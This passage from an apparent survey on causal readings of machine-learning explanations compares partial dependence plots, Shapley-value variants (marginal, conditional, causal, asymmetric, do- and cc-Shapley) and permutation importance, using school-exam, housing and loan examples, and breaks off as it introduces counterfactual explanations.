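Zhao and Hastie's main example uses house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They trained three kinds of black-box model and plotted the effect of nitrogen oxides, a form of air pollution. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those features block every back-door path. On these assumptions, prices hardly respond to pollution up to a concentration of about 0.67 on the dataset's scale and then drop. This contradicts the smooth relationship presumed in an earlier analysis of the same data. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unrecorded confounder, and they describe their causal assumptions as subjective judgements.

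The same data show how a descendant can reverse the sign of an effect. Houses further from the city's employment centres cost more, but the models predict a lower price when distance increases and the other inputs stay fixed. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay for proximity, but that the drawbacks of central districts, such as more crime, outweigh it. If so, the raw data show the total effect of distance, including its effect through crime, while the model experiment shows only the direct effect.

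This reading requires that no hidden variable affects both the feature held fixed and the outcome. In the exam example, talent affects both the mock mark and the final. Tuition's total effect on the final and its direct effect with the mock mark held fixed are both 2, but its input effect is 1. An input effect may therefore be neither the total nor the direct effect in the world.

In two other datasets, effects that looked large in the raw data were mostly smaller in the plots. Among 398 car models from 1970 to 1982, acceleration was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but its partial dependence was small and differed in direction across the three kinds of model. Among nearly 40,000 news articles, those with more emotional titles had up to 30% more shares, but in the plot the title itself accounted for no more than 10%. Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires an accurate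 model, enough domain knowledge to defend the backdoor criterion, and a suitable plot. They recommend treating such plots as a source of hypotheses to test in a carefully designed study.

### Using a model to find direct causes

The backdoor criterion requires a good deal of knowledge about the causal graph. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, assume less and aim for less. They want to know only whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome, not how large its effect is. For features that are either 0 or 1, they take the difference

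P(Y = 1 | X_i = 1, x′) − P(Y = 1 | X_i = 0, x′)

where the model supplies both probabilities and x′ stands for the case's other features. The mean of this difference over all cases is the average model intervention effect, which is an average input effect.

Cheng and colleagues make three assumptions. The data must be faithful to a causal graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data exactly. And no feature may be an effect of the outcome, which experts can often rule out even if they don't know how the features affect one another. They then prove that, if there are also no hidden variables, a feature has a non-zero average effect on the prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of Y. The proof uses the fact that once all the direct causes are fixed, the remaining features carry no further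 information about Y, so an exact model's predictions do not depend on them.

The proof has a gap because effects can cancel out. If a direct cause raises the probability of the outcome by 0.4 in half the cases and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The proof shows that a direct cause makes a difference in individual cases, but not that the average of these differences is non-zero.

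Hidden variables weaken the result further. Direct causes still have non-zero effects, but so do the recorded causes of a hidden direct cause, which Cheng and colleagues call activators, and its recorded effects, which they call proxies. They accept both as substitutes for the hidden cause in an explanation. That is reasonable for checking whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for deciding what to change. For example, the mock mark is a proxy for talent, and raising it does not raise the final mark.

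A feature that is not a direct cause of the outcome can also have a non-zero effect on the prediction. Suppose that tuition helped only with the mock, so that Y = U. The best predictor would then be Ŷ = X2 − X1. Typing one more hour into the tuition field would lower the prediction by one mark, because if two pupils have the same mock mark, the one who had less tuition is more talented. A real hour of tuition would change neither the prediction nor the final mark. Cheng and colleagues show that such a false positive arises when a feature causes a proxy or shares a hidden cause with one. They propose discarding any feature that is statistically independent of the outcome. This works here because tuition and final marks would be unrelated. It would fail if tuition also improved attendance, attendance improved final marks, and the school recorded attendance, because tuition would then be correlated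 with the outcome without being a direct cause.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not remove another kind of false positive, which arises from an "inducing path", on which every recorded variable is both a collider and a cause of the outcome. If a good mock mark gave pupils confidence and so improved their final marks, the path from tuition through the mock and talent to the final would be an inducing path. In simulations with four hidden variables, they found between 2 and 10 such cases per 100 random graphs.

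The theorems were tested on random causal systems with 40 to 80 variables, with a logistic regression and a random forest trained on 10,000 cases from each system. Without hidden variables, agreement between the direct causes and the features with non-zero effects was around 99% in sparse graphs and 93% in dense ones. With hidden variables that had recorded stand-ins, agreement was between 84% and 99%. The theorems do not cover hidden direct causes without stand-ins. Agreement was 80% to 86% with two such causes and 69% to 74% with six.

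It is unclear what these percentages measure. The printed formula divides the number of features in either group by the number of direct causes, so it cannot give less than 100%. One table labels the figure a recall rate, which would be the share of direct causes that the method finds. If so, the figures don't show how many other features it wrongly flags, which is the risk most of the theory concerns.

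A simulation of car insurance shows why the assumption that the model is exact matters. The cost of a claim for the insured car had three direct causes: damage to the car, its value, and theft. The logistic regression and the random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six features with the largest average effects all described damage or theft. In the random forest, the severity of the accident, which is not a direct cause, ranked fourth and fifth. The causes identified can therefore differ between equally accurate models. According to Cheng and colleagues, experts who already know the causes can use the method to choose the model whose largest effects match those causes.

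### Estimating effects in the world without a model to explain

Someone who wants to know about the world could also leave the predictive model out. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to read a table of observations and estimate the world effect of every feature on the outcome. The quantity it estimates is

τ_i = (E[Y | do(X_i = +1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)]) / σ_Y

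where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. It measures how far the average outcome moves when someone raises a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. For the exam data, FADO should report a positive number for tuition and zero for the mock mark.

The training data came from 11 families of simulated causal systems, some with nonlinear effects and some with hidden confounders. At each of 150,000 training steps, a program drew several systems at random, generated a table from each, calculated the true effects from the known equations, and adjusted the transformer to reduce its squared error. FADO receives each new table without a causal graph or experimental data.

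Flaxman and colleagues compared it with SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's prediction among its features using the Shapley value. They built small systems with known structures and averaged the results over 50 versions of each:

| Structure | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes Y | X1 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Z causes both X1 and Y | X1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
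| X1 causes X2, which causes Y | X1 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| X1 causes X2, which causes Y | X2 | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Y causes X1 | X1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| X1 and Y both cause C | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The methods' scores differ most for effects of the outcome, such as C, and for causes that act through another feature. SHAP gives C a high score because a model that predicts Y uses C, and it gives X1 in the chain a low score because X1 adds little once the model has X2. Both scores are reasonable descriptions of the model. Flaxman and colleagues point out that even the "interventional" version of SHAP is causal only relative to a graph with no arrows between features. That graph is correct for the fields of an input form but usually wrong for the world. FADO finds the right features in all of these systems but underestimates their real effects, often by half.

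In larger simulations with five features, linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. With hidden confounders, the correlations were 0.83 for FADO and 0.48 for SHAP. The test systems came from the same kinds of simulator as the training systems, which favours FADO. LiNGAM, an older method designed for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, did slightly better in the setting that fits its assumptions, with a correlation of 1.00.

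Some effects cannot be determined from observations. Suppose that X and Y are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, then τ is 1.2, and if Y causes X, then τ is 0, but both systems produce the same data. If the two were equally common in training, the best answer for FADO would be the average, 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. Flaxman and colleagues prove that no method that uses only observations can have a lower worst-case squared error than this answer. FADO therefore still relies on causal assumptions, which come from the choice of simulated systems, and a user cannot easily inspect how they affect a particular estimate.

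The results on real data are mixed. In a marketing experiment, a retailer chose customers at random to receive an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a "leak" column, a noisy copy of the outcome that cannot affect it. SHAP ranked the leak first. FADO also gave the leak a large effect, +1.03, and gave the e-mail −0.01, although the e-mail's measured effect was +0.22. FADO had avoided this mistake in the small simulations, where it gave variables caused by Y a score of zero. In a laboratory light tunnel with known effects, FADO gave 0.92 to a passive sensor that affects nothing and 0.66 to the blue light, whose true effect was 1.70. Its uncertainty estimates did flag such sensors, however.

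FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the experimental results. CausalPFN, a similar system that must be told which column is the treatment, reached 0.96. Flaxman and colleagues recommend using FADO to rank features, not to estimate the size of effects, but its ranking was also wrong in the marketing data.

### Does explanation need the true causal model?

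In *Position*, Amir-Hossein Karimi argues that explainable AI is a causal problem throughout. Researchers disagree about methods and metrics, and many blame the lack of a ground truth for explanations. Karimi replies that the causal model governing the system is that ground truth, and that researchers have barely tried to find it.

The formal argument covers six questions. Two are about the data: what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them. Two are about the model: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about decisions: why the model made this one, and why it would have decided differently on another input. Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true structural causal model M implies, and states two theorems:

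- **Sufficiency:** given standard assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounders, full access to M is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely.
- **Necessity:** if another causal model differs from M in at least one equation, or in the distribution of its background variables, it gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions.

Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition, because if the right answer is whatever M implies, anyone who has M can work it out. That answer may still not help anyone. Karimi acknowledges that even a perfect causal model of individual pixels would need translating into concepts people use.

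Necessity depends on the assumption that the six questions form a "separating family", meaning that any two different causal models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one question. This assumption is very nearly the theorem itself, because it implies that any model other than M answers some question differently from M, and therefore incorrectly. The proof adds little to this, so the theorem is only as plausible as the assumption.

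Karimi defends the assumption for models that have different graphs but imply the same observational data, because at least one arrow must point in a different direction and an intervention there would reveal the difference. This argument is good for that case, but models can also differ in ways that no experiment reveals. Suppose we replace talent in the exam example with "lack of talent", U′ = −U, and write Y = 2·X1 − U′ and X2 = X1 − U′. Every prediction about tuition and marks stays the same, including what a particular pupil would have scored with more tuition. The two models differ only if the answer to the question about underlying factors depends on the direction in which we measure something that nobody observes. We could exclude such duplicates from the class of models, but then the assumption would hold partly because we chose the class to fit it.

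The necessity theorem is also weaker than the slogan that explanation requires the true causal model. A wrong model must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions, but it may answer the others correctly, and few people need all six answers. For example, an analyst at the school who wrongly believes that tuition has no influence on the mock will get the world effect of tuition on the prediction wrong. She will still measure both input effects correctly, because she only has to query f.

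The two questions about the model can be answered without the world's causal model. Karimi nearly agrees, distinguishing the world's causal model from the trained model's own and assigning questions about internal architecture to the second. In a neural network with fixed weights, the variables of that second causal model are the layers and outputs, and the equations are the network's computations. The network's owner already has all of these. The proof still raises the problem of hidden confounders for the question of how the model turns inputs into outputs, but, as explained earlier, that problem disappears when the investigator sets the inputs.

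Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but real classifiers approximate. Karimi also concedes that the proposal replaces one hard problem with another. Causal discovery from data needs large samples, often cannot determine which of two variables causes the other, and can give wrong results when there are hidden common causes. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, but recommends approximate causal models where people intend to act on the explanation.

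An explanation therefore needs more or less of the world's causal model depending on which effect the question is about, and everyday language often doesn't specify this. "Would it have been different with three late payments instead of four?" could be about the model's score for the same form with the 4 changed to a 3, which one query can answer. It could be about the score of a borrower who had actually made one more payment on time, and who might then also have had less debt. Or it could be about whether that borrower would have repaid the loan, which queries to the model can't answer without assumptions about the world.

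## What happens to the other features when one is set

To find the score a loan applicant would get with three late payments, an analyst keeps the rest of the application as it is. But to measure an input's average effect, or how much each input contributed to a score, the analyst has to choose values for the other inputs. Suppose a health model takes a person's height and weight, and the analyst sets the height to 190 cm. If the weights come from the whole population, some queries will describe a very tall person with an infant's weight. If they come only from people who are about 190 cm tall, every query is realistic, but the results mix the effect of height with the effect of weight.

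Averaging over the whole population gives a marginal expectation, and averaging over people of the right height gives a conditional expectation. Most of the dispute over which to use has been about the Shapley value, which Datta and colleagues used to combine experiments on groups of inputs.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In machine learning, the members are the features of one case, and the earnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised this use in 2017 with their method SHAP.

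Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S have the values of the case in question. Starting with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much v changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so

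φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four properties, and only this formula has all four. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. A feature that never changes v gets zero. Two features that always change v by the same amount get equal values. If v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

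All four properties are about v, so they don't specify how to calculate v(S) when some features are missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that how to do this is often the most consequential choice in the method. They note that marginal and conditional expectations agree only when the features are independent, and that every attribution method makes such assumptions.

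### The argument for marginal expectations

Janzing and colleagues make their case with the two-input example, f(x1, x2) = x1 with inputs that always agree in the records. For a case in which both are 1, the calculation is:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | 1/2 |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 |
| φ_1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| φ_2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The only difference is in v({2}). If we observe that x2 is 1, we know x1 is 1 too, so the conditional expectation is 1, and x2 gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4. This is as much credit as x1 gets, even though the model never uses x2. If we set x2 to 1 instead, x1 is still 1 only half the time, so x2 gets no credit.

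This seems to contradict the rule that a feature that changes nothing gets zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to v. With conditional expectations, adding x2 changes v even though f does not depend on x2.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal expectations on causal grounds: setting one input field leaves the others unchanged, so the expected output under intervention is a marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve on this, but Janzing and colleagues consider these attempts mistaken because they think the approximation was already correct. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision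 trees, use marginal expectations by default.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where they took α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the correct credit for a feature with coefficient α_j. They simulated Gaussian data with three features, one of which had a coefficient of zero, and then with ten features, three of which did. They also used real data, consisting of 10,299 records of smartphone measurements of people's daily activities. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 features at random, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random record. In all these tests the marginal values were closer to this credit, and in the simulations they were most precise for the features with a coefficient of zero.

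These tests can't settle the dispute, because their benchmark, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, a result that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) also use in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. The marginal version therefore had to match the benchmark, apart from sampling error. The tests do show that the two versions can differ on ordinary correlated data, but the case for the marginal version rests on the causal argument.

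### What a feature reveals

Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different purposes. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". A conditional value describes what a feature reveals to someone who knows how the features vary together but can see only part of the form. It measures how much their expected prediction changes when they learn that feature's entry, averaged over the orders in which they might see the entries.

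That can help when the model is only a means of studying something else. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response equal to the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to pick out a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values give credit to both genes when the lasso leaves out one that matters and uses a correlated one instead.

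An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, gave better results than the lasso with marginal values and much the same benefit as the conditional calculation. Tuning and training it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Neither approach can identify which gene in a correlated group affects the response, so both produce lists of candidates for further testing.

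For loans, Chen and colleagues favour marginal values. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average applicant's values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This test is also somewhat circular, because replacing a feature with its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal value. It is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries are responsible for her score, but it doesn't show whether she can change them.

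Conditional values can even give credit to a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index, which the model never received, to the features to explain, it got conditional credit and the other features' credit fell. They suggest that conditional values could expose a model that reconstructs a protected feature, such as race, from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers want explanations to include such indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output.

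A drawback of conditional values is that they depend on which features the analyst lists. If the two-input example also listed a third feature that always equals the other two, each of the three would get 1/6, although f would be the same.

A more serious cost is that they ignore how the model responds to inputs that never occur. Four functions fit the log in the two-input example equally well, and their Shapley values at (1,1) are:

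| Function | Conditional (φ_1, φ_2) | Marginal (φ_1, φ_2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x1 or x2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Conditional values cannot distinguish any of these functions. An analyst could in principle calculate these values from a long enough log without running an experiment, so they belong to the association level of Pearl's hierarchy. An analyst who uses them gives up the main advantage of being able to query the model.

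### Adding the world's causal graph

Neither version takes account of how the features affect one another in the world. Several proposals do, and the school's model from the previous section shows how they differ. There the prediction is Ŷ = X1 + X2 (hours of tuition plus mock mark), the mock mark is tuition plus talent, and the real final mark is twice the tuition plus talent. Suppose that pupils average 3 hours of tuition and a talent of 50, so the average mock mark is 53 and the average prediction is 56. A pupil with 5 hours and a mock mark of 55 gets a prediction of 60, four marks above average. Suppose also that pupils with a mock mark of 55 have had 3.5 hours of tuition on average. The credit for this pupil is then:

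| Version | Tuition | Mock mark | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 2 | How much does the entry in each field change the prediction? |
| Conditional | 2.75 | 1.25 | How much does learning each entry change the prediction we expect? |
| Causal | 3 | 1 | How much does a real change in each feature change the prediction? |
| Asymmetric | 4 | 0 | How much does each feature add once we know its causes? |
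| do-Shapley | 4 | 0 | How much does a real change in each feature change the final mark? |
| cc-Shapley | 4 | 1.25 | How much does each entry tell us about the final mark when we set the other feature? |

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, calculate v(S) from world interventions. If the pupil really takes 5 hours of tuition, the average mock mark rises to 55, so v({1}) = 5 + 55 = 60. If an examiner raises the mock mark to 55, nobody's tuition changes, so v({2}) = 3 + 55 = 58. The conditional version gives v({2}) = 58.5, because a good mock mark is evidence of tuition. Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's Shapley value into a direct effect, which the feature has with the others unchanged, and an indirect effect, which it has by changing them. Of tuition's 3 marks, 2 are direct and 1 is indirect. Marginal Shapley values include only direct effects,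 so a root cause that acts through other features, such as a genetic marker, may get no credit.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal values explain the prediction for a 13-degree day in the same way in autumn and in winter, though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal values give the season credit because it affects the temperature. In a second example, a model predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores the temperature. Temperature gets no causal credit here, because changing it would not change the season. Conditional values treat both examples alike, because the correlation between season and temperature is the same.

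Frye and colleagues instead keep conditional expectations but use causal knowledge to restrict the average to orders in which known causes come before their effects. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values can differ between features that change v equally. The method needs only a partial causal ordering. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and put age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and they attributed roughly 3% of the model's accuracy to it. Much of the information the network gets from marital status, occupation and working hours is therefore predictable from sex.

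Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change when a causal link of zero strength is added. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of 1/4. If the first input is then said to precede the second, with a causal strength of zero, the values change to 0 and 1/2. Because the method relies on conditional expectations, it also gives a feature credit for a correlation that comes from a hidden common cause. Causal values avoid this but require more information. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that offers both methods. Users must supply a partial causal ordering for either one, and for causal values they must also specify which groups of features are subject to confounding.

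The do-Shapley value has the same formula as the causal version but can also describe the real outcome. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, designed it for processes that nobody can run at will, such as customers' decisions to stay with a streaming service. They prove that it is the only measure with four properties they consider desirable. One is that a feature with no causal effect gets zero, which is why the mock mark gets zero in the table. Estimating do-Shapley values from records requires the causal graph and restrictions on hidden common causes. It can also require a lot of computation, since d features form 2^d sets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the computation by grouping sets that are equivalent given the graph, so that it grows with the complexity of the graph instead.

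In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) address an error that arises when one feature is a collider. In their example, a doctor tests blood glucose for signs of diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. With their numbers, a patient with a glucose reading of 133 has a 50% chance of diabetes after an average breakfast of 60 units of carbohydrate, but only a 4% chance after one of 80 units, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader might mistake for a protective effect.

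Their solution is to observe the feature of interest but to set the others by intervention:

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

These differences replace the changes in v in the Shapley formula. Setting the glucose level cuts its connection to both diabetes and breakfast, so breakfast no longer carries any information about diabetes and gets a value of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature the graph separates from the outcome likewise gets zero. They observe the feature of interest rather than set it because glucose does not cause diabetes in their model, so setting glucose would give it zero too. In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley values reversed the sign.

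The collider result describes diabetes rather than the trained model. Entering a larger breakfast into an accurate model lowers the predicted risk, so a marginal value that reflects this is correct. cc-Shapley also requires a known causal graph without hidden confounders, and two newly fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context. The values need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as the pupil's credits show (4 + 1.25 = 5.25).

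Other questions about causal contribution lead to still other measures. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, consider a late train A that delays train B, which delays train C. One can ask how much less late C would have been if B had been on time, or how much delay B added to the delay caused by A. They conclude that different notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons.

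### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal expectations is that they require predictions for impossible cases. In the census data of Frye and colleagues, a filled-in record can combine "never married" with "husband". Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that testing the importance of pregnancy this way requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Training did not constrain the model's output for such inputs.

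Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. This method has the same problem as marginal expectations, because it replaces a feature's value without regard to the rest of the record. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models on it. When the features were independent, the importance rankings were correct for every type of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above three others with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

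A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 is irrelevant. x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, so in nearly all records both are high or both are low. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same region as the query. A query with a high x1 and a low x2 has no training records nearby, so its region may extend to the records where both are low, and some trees then predict a low outcome. Shuffling x2 creates many such queries, so x2 appears to matter. The neural networks had a different problem, which was that predictions across 100 networks varied far more away from the data than close to it.

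Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found much larger distortions in the Boston housing data. One of their models was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, compared with an average house price of about 22.5, SHAP gave the property-tax rate a value of 448. The model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of the queries used to calculate that value. Permutation importance was also distorted. The share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220, which fell to 0.72 when Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only plausible shuffles.

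The distortion was small for a random forest. For a neural network, the most important features stayed the same, but unrestricted shuffling made access to highways look about four times as important as restricted shuffling did. High accuracy on real houses doesn't guarantee sensible predictions for impossible ones. The regression that produced the absurd prices was the most accurate of the three models on test data, where it explained about 92% of the variance, compared with 85% for the network and 80% for the forest.

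### Whether impossible inputs matter

Defenders of marginal expectations can reply that a response to an impossible input is still how the model actually behaves. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes this point with the example of teenage grandmothers. Someone who wants to reconstruct a model's decision boundary may not care whether such people exist, and users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles a wide range of hypothetical cases.

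The reply is correct but incomplete. The housing model does return a price of about −1,000 for that query, and the random forest trained on x1 and x2 does depend on x2 where it had no data. Hooker and Mentch call the forest's importance score for x2 misleading because they compare it with the formula that generated the outcomes, which does not include x2. The score is correct for someone who asks only whether the forest uses x2. A model's behaviour where it had no data can also have consequences, for instance when a clerk mistypes a weight or the population changes after training.

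The reply is less convincing about the size of an effect. An average over all the queries gives impossible cases the same weight as real ones, and a few extreme predictions can dominate it. Two neural networks that agree on every real case can also get different importance scores because they extrapolate differently. The importance score an applicant receives may therefore partly reflect accidents of training that never affected anyone's application. The score is true of the model, but it may not explain the model's decisions in practice.

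One can estimate how much this matters by changing the artificial inputs and repeating the analysis. In *DECAF*, the computer scientist Lei You (2026) compared a model's responses to pairs of inputs, such as photographs with the same object and different backgrounds, while gradually revealing both from a blank starting point. *DECAF* counts the part of the response that agrees in direction with the difference in output between the complete images as evidence. It counts responses to pairs whose complete images get nearly the same output as fragility. In an audit of image classifiers, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled, so most of the increase had little to do with how the models treat complete photographs. The method can't establish whether the response occurred because the partly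 revealed images were too unlike the training data or for another reason, such as a case being close to a decision boundary.

The problem is smallest for narrow questions. For example, changing four late payments to three on a real form produces another form that could easily exist. The problem is worst for features that are almost copies of each other, because changing one alone almost always creates an implausible case.

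### Keeping the queries plausible

Analysts can avoid impossible inputs in several ways, but each changes the question or adds an assumption.

The most direct way to keep the filled-in values plausible is to use conditional expectations, but these give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. They also require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) approximates this distribution with nearest neighbours. To fill in the weight of someone 190 cm tall, the method finds the training cases closest in height and uses their weights. With dozens of known features, even the closest case may not be very similar, so the filled-in values may again be implausible.

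Borgonovo and colleagues instead predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that this prediction leaves unexplained. The resulting values can still fall outside the range of the data, so they first convert every feature to a normal distribution and convert it back afterwards. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another.

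Unlike conditional Shapley values, this measure assigns zero importance to an input the model ignores. But it measures only what a feature adds to the others. In the simulation with ten features, the true importance of x1 under restricted shuffling falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula stays at 1. If two inputs always agree, no plausible query can change one without the other, so both get an importance of zero even if the model is f = x1. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs and retraining the model.

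Retraining avoids artificial queries. The analyst removes a feature, or shuffles it before training, and measures how much accuracy the new model loses on real cases. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important when they shuffled it for a trained forest but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The new forest could get similar information from other features. Retraining measures how necessary temperature is for predicting rentals, but it doesn't explain the original forest, which may have relied on temperature heavily.

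Another option is to make only small changes. To draw an accumulated local effects plot, the analyst divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each real case in an interval, the analyst sets the feature to the interval's lower and upper ends, keeps the other features fixed, and records the difference in the prediction. A person about 190 cm tall might be entered as 189 and 191 cm, but never as 150 cm. The analyst then averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get a curve. Because the curve combines small effects measured on different people, it may not show how a large change would affect the prediction for any one of them. Borgonovo and colleagues derived two importance scores from such plots. One was far from the true values in their simulation, and the other treated the correlated features as if they were independent.

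Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that the analyst can vary each one without creating impossible cases. For the school, these would be tuition and talent, and the prediction X1 + X2 becomes 2 × tuition + talent. Marginal and conditional expectations then agree, and adding an hour of tuition changes the prediction as much as a real extra hour would. But this requires knowing the factors and how they produce the inputs, and the result no longer shows how much the model relies on each field of the form. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead reports the model's use of a feature separately from the feature's dependence on others.

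Plausible queries do not necessarily make explanations clearer to readers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), professional analysts rated the clarity of different versions of the Shapley value. The version they rated clearest fills in each missing feature independently of the others, which produces even more impossible cases than the marginal version.

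## Counterfactual explanations of single decisions

A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what would have got her the loan, which dividing her score among her features does not. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one to everybody affected by an automated decision. The explanation identifies the variable values that led to the model's score, and other values of those variables that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. For example, the applicant who scored 41 with four late payments would have scored 57 with two and got the loan.

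*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares counterfactual explanations with the counterfactuals of causal inference. Both are if-then statements with an untrue "if". In causal inference, a medical researcher, for example, chooses the "if" (the patient takes the drug) and estimates the "then", usually as an average over many patients. Someone explaining a model's decision instead starts with the "then" they want (the bank approves the loan) and searches for an "if" that would produce it for one person.

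Shmueli and colleagues also describe the relationship as causal in the first field and correlational in the second. "Correlational" accurately describes how the inputs in the second field relate to real-world outcomes, but the inputs cause the model's prediction, even if the model learned from correlations.

### Finding the smallest change

Many changes to an application might lead to approval, including absurd ones, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Training adjusts a model's weights, but to find a counterfactual they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input:

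min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

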